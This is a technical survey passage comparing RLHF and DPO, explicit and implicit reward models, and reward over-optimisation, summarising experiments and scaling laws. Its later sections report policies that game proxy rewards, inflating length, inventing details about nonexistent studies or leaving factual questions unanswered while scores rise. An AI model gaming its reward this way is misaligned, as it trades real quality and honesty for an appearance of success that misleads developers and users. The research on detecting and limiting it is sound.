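Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too weak than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn the value of every partial answer. They credit Nika and colleagues (2024) with observing earlier that the optimal policy can be more complicated than the reward. Developers have used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that judging answers takes a smaller network than writing them.

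The experiments testing these predictions used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with a public harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen. The weak reward model had only its output layer and last block trained, and the strong reward model was the classifier itself. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

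These results agree with the theory, but the experiment gave RLHF a perfect reward in the cases where it did better. In practice, a developer doesn't know the true reward or the optimal policy, so they can't tell which row of the first table applies. A reward model's errors may come from noisy labels or too few pairs rather than too small a network. The theory also assumes that the policy stage finds the exact optimum, whereas PPO is sensitive to its settings.

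### A simple reward with a limited number of pairs

The results above assume unlimited data. Shi and colleagues also construct a task in which both models can represent the right answer but DPO needs more pairs to find it. Swamy and colleagues propose this kind of statistical advantage.

In this task, the model writes two tokens. Each token has d features, but the true reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A learning method that assumes most weights are zero can exploit this sparsity, but not with DPO, because DPO's score for the first token must also account for the likely second token. This brings in many more features, so the policy has to fit dense weights even though the reward's weights are sparse.

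With n pairs, and leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the squared errors in the predicted reward gaps are

explicit reward model: at most √(k · log d / n)

DPO: at least d / n

For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these formulas give 0.03 for the reward model and 0.10 for DPO. With 10 million pairs they give 0.003 and 0.001, so they no longer guarantee that the reward model does better. They don't prove that DPO does better either, because the reward model's formula is an upper limit and DPO's is a lower limit.

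The corresponding limits for the finished policies are less useful to a developer. RLHF's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of the order of (k · log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO's is at least of the order of d / n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without those factors, the limits for 100,000 pairs are 0.17 and 0.10. A clear advantage in estimating the reward therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy at the same sample size.

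The proof also depends on conditions that are absent from ordinary training. The reward model is trained with a penalty that favours weights of exactly zero, and the weights for the second token are fixed at their correct values. A standard reward model has no such penalty, so it would need some other bias towards simple functions to gain the same advantage.

Shi and colleagues tested whether real networks behave similarly by training GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels the better and the safer answer separately. They compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward, starting both from the same supervised model. The explicit reward model outperformed the implicit one on both kinds of label when there were fewer pairs. This supports the claim that an explicit reward model learns more from limited data, at least for a small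 model, but the test measured how well each reward predicted preferences, not the quality of the text a policy would write.

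## How explicit and implicit rewards rank unseen answers

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that DPO training also produces an implicit reward model. The policy could therefore label its own new samples without an explicit reward model. This works only if the implicit reward accurately ranks answers outside the training pairs.

### One network with two possible outputs

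A developer can start both kinds of reward model from the same language model and train them on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Only the way they compute the score has to differ. Write h(x, y) for the network's internal state after it has processed the prompt and the whole completion. The explicit reward is

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

where u is a list of weights learned in training. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens y_t of the completion, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes it:

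β Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. The explicit score depends on the state at the end of the completion, while the implicit score depends on how likely each token was in its position.

Computing the implicit reward requires both the policy and its reference model. When the reference model is unavailable, evaluators set π_ref to 1, according to *Reward Auditor* (2025), so the reward depends only on the policy's log-probability.

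Researchers disagree about whether explicit or implicit rewards should handle unfamiliar data better. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) claims that explicit reward models perform worse when the data change, whereas the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. Most direct comparisons have found the explicit reward more accurate.

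### Accuracy on data from other sources

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit rewards on three datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. The figures below are averages over the three models.

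| Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, neither reward was consistently better. On the other datasets, the explicit reward had the higher average for all nine combinations of model and training data.

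Data from another source can differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also used Gemma-2B to test each change separately. For new prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. For new answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write the answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward in both tests. Across all five out-of-distribution settings, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

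However, when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than its explicit reward on two of the five other datasets. The implicit reward also scored higher on RewardBench, 60.1% to 56.3%, mostly because it led by 12 points on reasoning. When the model was trained on either of the other two training datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

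*RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports a wider gap. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an open chat model, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size ranked between 61.9% and 70.0% correctly. These models learned from different data, so the benchmark doesn't replicate the controlled comparison. But it shows that a developer who uses a published DPO model to label preferences may get labels only slightly better than chance on difficult pairs.

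#### What the difference does to repeated training

Iterative DPO exposes the labeller to both kinds of change, because the prompts are new and the policy's answers shift from round to round. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. One set of runs used an explicit reward model for the scores, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

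| Labeller | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The extra rounds raised the win rate by 3.8 points with explicit labels and 1.0 with implicit ones. The final lead of 2.7 points is suggestive but not conclusive, because with 805 questions each win rate near the end has a standard error of a little over one point, and the result comes from a single small model. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the accuracy tests, and even the weaker labeller didn't make the policy worse.

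### Why implicit rewards depend on particular tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain the gap by asking what one training step on a pair does to the score of some other answer, y′, to a prompt x′. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the internal states fixed and train only the last layer. For the explicit reward, the change is proportional to

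⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

Training raises a new answer's score if the model's internal state for it is more similar to the state for the preferred answer than to the state for the rejected one. These states largely encode meaning, so the training can carry over to an answer with entirely different words.

The implicit reward behaves differently. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, with the invented probabilities below, and a training pair marks "yes" as preferred to "no". The step raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount and leaves the other two alone. The softmax then rescales all four probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Apart from a common factor, the implicit rewards change as follows:

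| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | +0.70 |
| Sure | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| No | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| Never | 0.10 | −0.30 |

"Sure" means the same as the preferred answer, "yes", but its implicit reward falls because some of its probability has shifted to "yes". The reward of "never" falls by exactly the same amount, so the step does not help the implicit reward rank "sure" above "never".

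For longer answers, the change in reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training pair. Each term is the similarity of the model's internal states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For tokens in the preferred answer, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical. It can be negative if they differ, most likely when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place. This is true of synonyms, so raising the reward of one phrasing can lower the reward of another.

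Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token answers with fixed internal states. If both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that never occurred as answers in training, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that a maximum-margin classifier fitted to the training answers' internal states would rank correctly. The theorem concerns new answers, but earlier work they cite proved that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts when the possible answers stay the same.

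To test the idea while training the whole network, they used statements that a model can agree or disagree with, and wrote a few standard answers by hand. The preferred answers agreed with the statements and the others disagreed. Both rewards, trained from four small language models, ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

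An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The wording may have contributed. All the reworded preferred answers began with "My response would be", and half of the original dispreferred answers began with "My judgement", so training would have made "My" less likely as an opening word. The theory describes this kind of cue, but with so few phrasings, other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

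### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary data, using six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions, with three runs for each model. Both kinds of reward fitted the training pairs almost perfectly.

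Each test set had 200 pairs. For three of them, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
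| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on every version of the chat answers. It stayed ahead on reworded answers mainly because it was already 10.6 points ahead on the originals. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, while translation into French lowered them by 10.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. Razin and colleagues conclude that the explicit reward is more robust to changes of wording, which is a broader claim than these figures support. They also attribute its initial lead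 to wording, since new test answers express familiar ideas in new words.

The results are clearer after training on mathematics. Both rewards ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on the mathematical part of RewardBench the explicit reward ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit one 51.5%, barely above chance. Razin and colleagues treat the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording because both datasets cover mathematics, though the datasets can also differ in other ways.

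When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. After training on chat, it led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it led by 14 points on code. The chat results after mathematical training are weak evidence about either reward, since all of them were below 50%. The evidence for the implicit reward's advantage is thus three results from one benchmark, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

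#### How these results fit with the earlier ones

The two sets of experiments disagree on two points. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference between the explicit and implicit rewards, while Razin and colleagues found a large one for chat. Lin and colleagues also found that, after training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, compared with 71.7% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did better in both subjects.

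The amount of training data may explain both differences. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback examples for one or two passes, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 for five passes. Shi and colleagues also found that the explicit reward did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when there were few pairs. A much larger training set contains more phrasings of the same idea, so an implicit reward's dependence on particular words should matter less on familiar data. No experiment has varied the number of pairs while also testing paraphrases and new subjects, so this remains a conjecture.

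#### Other differences between the two rewards

Unlike the explicit reward, the implicit reward uses the internal state at every token and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Either difference could have caused the gap, so Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward on the average of all the internal states in the answer, and an implicit reward without a reference model. The pattern stayed the same in both tests, and also when they changed the learning rate and β.

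They also tested a generative reward model, which is given a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the reward. After chat training, this model scored 71.4% on familiar data and 66.6% on reworded or translated answers, against 64.6% and 60.2% for the implicit reward. Both rewards use token probabilities, so using them is not a problem in itself. The implicit reward differs in using the probabilities of the answer's own words rather than that of a fixed word after the answer.

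For a developer choosing a labeller, changes of wording probably matter most, because the candidates for one prompt usually cover the same subject in different words. This favours the explicit reward. The explicit reward also separated answers more widely, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations on the chat test set, against 0.81 for the implicit reward. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward trains a policy, and Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider gaps made reinforcement learning easier.

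### Ranking answers without learning to write them

Another possible reason for the implicit reward's lower accuracy, under the generation–verification hypothesis, is that writing a correct answer is harder to learn than judging one. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also raises the probability that the model writes it, so the model seems to have to learn to write correct answers in order to judge them.

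Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. Multiplying a reference policy's probability of every correct answer by e^(m/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new policy whose implicit reward puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by exactly m. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(m/β), which is about 22,000 when m = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy writes one about once in 45,000, although its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

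The proof shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will produce it. The limit on the probability is also very loose when β is small. At β = 0.01, the value in the next experiment, a margin of 1 allows growth by a factor of e^100, so the limit rules out nothing in practice.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method efficiently finds a valid one in every large graph. Razin and colleagues generated ten-point graphs with at least one such cycle and, for each graph, paired a valid route with an invalid one. Starting from Pythia-1B, they trained both rewards on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200 others.

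| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, but its policy produced no correct cycles when asked for one route per graph. The policy hadn't learned to write correct answers reliably, but it could have improved a great deal and still failed every time in this test, because a random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle only about once in 181,000 attempts. Training can widen the gap between a valid route and an invalid one just by making the invalid one less likely.

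This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate correct answers before it can rank them accurately. A task can be much harder to solve than to check without making the implicit reward less accurate. Implicit rewards were less accurate in other experiments, including those of Swamy and colleagues, but dependence on particular tokens could also explain this, so those results are weaker evidence for the generation–verification hypothesis than they first appeared.

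The hypothesis remains a possible explanation of why DPO policies write worse answers than policies trained with a reward model. A policy that ranks routes almost perfectly but can't write one doesn't contradict that explanation. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may explain the difference between policies, and suggest that dependence on particular tokens may also contribute. One artificial task also doesn't show that an implicit reward never needs more data or a larger network than an explicit one.

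*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (ICML workshop, 2025) argues that DPO generalises less well because generating good answers is usually harder than judging them, and that fitting the DPO objective requires a larger model. The Hamiltonian-cycle result contradicts the first argument as a general explanation of ranking accuracy, but it doesn't test how much capacity a model needs on ordinary text. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* separately argues that DPO can reverse the order of preferences if the policy network lacks the capacity to represent the true reward.

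The workshop paper also identifies token-level learning as a cause, because large vocabularies full of rare words make training inefficient. It proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward and summing the raw token scores. In the example with four answers, this would stop the reward of "sure" from falling when training favours "yes", but that reward still wouldn't rise if the internal states were fixed. The modified score is also no longer the policy's log-probability ratio, so it loses the exact link to the optimal policy that DPO relies on.

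## What happens when the reward model is wrong

An explicit reward model usually ranks reworded answers better than an implicit one, but still gets many pairs wrong. These mistakes do more damage than you would expect from their number, because sampling and training both favour completions whose scores are too high.

### From a bias in the pairs to a habit of the policy

Suppose judges choose the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the longer one log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If the model's rankings are then used to label new pairs, the longer of two equally good summaries is preferred every time. Even a shorter summary whose quality is worth 0.3 more loses, because that is less than the 0.41 added for length.

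If the policy writes eight summaries of each post, the one with the highest score is likely to be among the longest. Training on it makes the policy write longer summaries, and the next round of sampling starts from there. Eventually the summaries are longer than any the judges compared. Their comparisons provide no evidence that extra length still helps, but the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases like this, where the score under the learned reward increases while true quality stops improving or falls.

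### Why more samples select for errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible answers. The policy writes A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature on which C does very well, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

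Best-of-n sampling returns C whenever at least one of the n samples is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise it returns A, unless every sample is B. The averages are therefore:

| Samples | Share of C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

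Drawing four samples improves the result because they nearly always include A. Drawing more mainly raises the chance of finding C, and from 19 samples onwards the result is worse than a single random answer. The average score never falls, so the developer can't see the decline from it. The reward model would also do well in a test on pairs of different answers from this policy, ordering 92% of them correctly, because C rarely appears.

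Training on a faulty reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) exactly calculates the best policy for a faulty reward in a model with five possible outputs. As the optimisation becomes stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40.

### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this decline develops in language models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs and used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with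 the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the supervised policy. With the supervised policy's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b the strength of over-optimisation, and both depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n would do best at d = 2, a divergence of 4, and would lose its whole gain by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

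Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

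Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the share of each gain in score that is real equals

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

When the noise has half the variance of true quality, two thirds of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as completions move away from its training data, as they do when it has learned that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to errors of this kind.

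### Direct training over-optimises too

DPO has no separate reward model whose errors could mislead it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this prevents overoptimization. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

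For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the supervised policy. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO kept the policies closer to their starting point, and the largest IPO model declined little or not at all.

With win rate in place of the gold score, Gao's formula for PPO fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the results show the same rise and fall as Gao's but don't confirm the exact formula.

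Part of the cause is different in direct training, because the loss does little to constrain the probability of completions that aren't in the training data. Length also contributes, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed where the decline occurred but didn't prevent it. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs showed no clear relation to the win rate, so a developer can't rely on that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

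### Measurements on newer models

More comparisons make a reward model more reliable, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the proxy-and-gold experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 samples. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

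Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of true quality across responses, K is the KL budget, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the comparisons. If K is larger, moving further can't raise the limit and risks following the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second term's limit by only about 40% when p is 1.

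The limit applies to every method that learns from the comparisons, including direct training without a reward model. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all others, so a comparison carries no information about similar responses, although real reward models depend on such similarities. The experiments can't distinguish the proposed formula from growth with log M for the smallest proxy, where the two fitted almost equally well. The experiments do clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, and they used no human labels.

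Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold score levelled off during training, whereas the older experiments found a decline. They used reinforcement learning with β = 0.005 to train policies built from Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The proxy reward models came from the same two base models, and the gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

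The average stayed stable even though behaviour changed greatly. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, and the Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
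|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | None | Not applicable | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, supervised | None | Not applicable | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

After training on the Llama proxy's scores, the Llama policy invented less, but it correctly answered only 2% of the neutral factual questions, down from 35%.

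Answers also grew longer, from 218 to 847 tokens for the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy. Differences in length accounted for 14–30% of the unmatched gain, depending on the combination. Yet the shorter response had won in 55.6% of the pairs used to train the proxies. Removing an overall preference for length from the data is not enough to stop a policy from writing longer answers, because the proxy may still reward features that add length, such as lists of resources.

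### Accuracy doesn't settle a reward model's worth

The two proxies that led to such different faults were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. Accuracy doesn't show which errors training will amplify, and it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why that distance matters. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across completions that the current policy writes for a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such completions. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each completion's probability separately, a small step on the average reward changes a completion's raw score in the softmax in proportion to

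π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward)

Suppose the policy writes each of two ordinary answers about half the time and an excellent one once in a million attempts. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1 ranks them correctly. But the two common answers score close to the average, and the excellent one has almost no probability, so each training step barely changes the policy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce almost no improvement in a realistic number of steps.

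Razin and colleagues prove that, for ordinary language models, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove that, in the simplest case, a reward model that ranks almost every pair in the wrong order can improve the policy quickly if it gives one good completion a much higher score than the rest.

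Experiments testing the theory trained Pythia-2.8B with reinforcement learning, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. The proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and completions from UltraFeedback. Another reward compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate but uninformative. All rewards were put on a common scale.

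| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

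The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For about the first two passes through the prompts, one proxy even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't imply that accuracy is harmful in general.

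Accuracy matters more as training continues. The gains from the proxy reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse. Accuracy also has to be measured on the policy's own completions. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's completions, and Razin and colleagues found that training a policy with such proxies worked poorly. When they tried public reward models on several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy.

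The argument about variance applies to training that uses the size of the score, as PPO does. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. SLiC-HF also uses only the order, so small gaps between scores should hinder it less than PPO.

### What the defences cost

#### A larger β

In the example with answers A, B and C, the supervised policy has an average true quality of 0.74. The optimal policy averages 0.55 at β = 0.005, 0.86 at β = 0.05 and 0.76 at β = 0.5. When β is very small, the optimal policy mostly produces C. A large β prevents this, but it also prevents most of the possible improvement. RSO also did best at an intermediate β.

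In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05, with only one run per setting. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the damage but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

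A small KL budget does not protect against errors on common answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case where the proxy greatly overrated an output that the policy already produced often. A search restricted to a narrow family of policies still raised the proxy score to 0.87 and cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on different samples of the data or from different starting points. Suppose three of them score a concise answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a padded one 0.4, 1.8 and 2.0. The padded answer ranks higher by average score, at 1.4 against 1.0, but the concise answer ranks higher by lowest score, at 0.9 against 0.4. Using the lowest score gives a worse result when the padded answer really is better and one reward model scores it too low.

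If all three reward models overvalue length, neither rule helps. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models that shared their pre-training made correlated errors. Training more reward models from the same base model therefore gives little protection against such errors.

#### Pessimistic distillation

Fisch and colleagues apply the same caution to distillation, in which the policy reproduces score gaps. Their objective maximises the policy's smallest improvement over the supervised policy under any reward model in a set. In practice they minimise

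loss = minᵢ [distillation loss for reward model i] + c · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term lets the policy match whichever reward model fits it best. The second penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to completions that the supervised policy writes, so it favours reward models that require less change. This second term is a KL divergence with the reference policy as its first argument, unlike the usual penalty, and it directly discourages likelihood displacement.

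The experiments with the ensemble used the same length-biased sets of Reddit summaries as those with plain distillation. For each set, the ensemble consisted of five reward models, trained on subsamples that differed in how often the longer summary won. When the longer summary won in at most half of the set's pairs, the ensemble generally did better than DPO, IPO and every method that used a single reward model. In these runs, the reward model that best matched the policy often came from a subsample with the opposite length bias.

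When the longer summary won in more than 60% of the pairs, plain distillation from one reward model did best, so caution lowered the reward. The simulated judge itself favoured longer summaries, so these training sets pushed the policy in a direction that the judge rewarded. On Anthropic's dialogues, which had no artificial bias added, the ensemble won 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

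This defence works only if the developer already suspects the bias. Fisch and colleagues built their ensemble from reward models that respond differently to length. Another ensemble, made from checkpoints of a single reward model's training, brought no gain. Adding the new penalty directly to DPO, without a reward model, did not improve on distillation either.

#### Fresh labels on current samples

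New human labels can correct the reward model in the region that the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the PPO formula becomes

gold score = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the formula gives 1.2 for one round, 2.6 for two and 4.0 for four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the last. The formula can't hold for very short rounds, and using more rounds doesn't remove the effect of random errors, which lower a. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which retraining with new feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains in later rounds.

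To correct errors in the proxy score, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of completions against the gold score during training and subtracted a penalty when the proxy score was far too high. With the same expected penalty, checking 20% of completions instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than none. A model performed these checks. The main training runs produced about 307,000 completions each, so having people check 20% would require about 61,000 human checks per run.

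Fresh labels take work to collect, but they don't restrict the policy as a large β does. They correct only the errors that labellers notice.

### When the judge resembles the labeller

A gold reward model can show whether training improved what the labels were meant to measure or only the proxy score. It can't show whether its own scores are right, because the experiment counts its errors as quality. Gao and colleagues point out that their results therefore leave out over-optimisation against the labels themselves.

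An ordinary comparison between two policies can also mislead when the judge and the labeller share a bias. Suppose both policies write equally good summaries, but one always writes the longer summary because it learned from a labeller that favours length. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time, that policy wins 60% of the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the lead looks conclusive. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the standard error without removing the bias.

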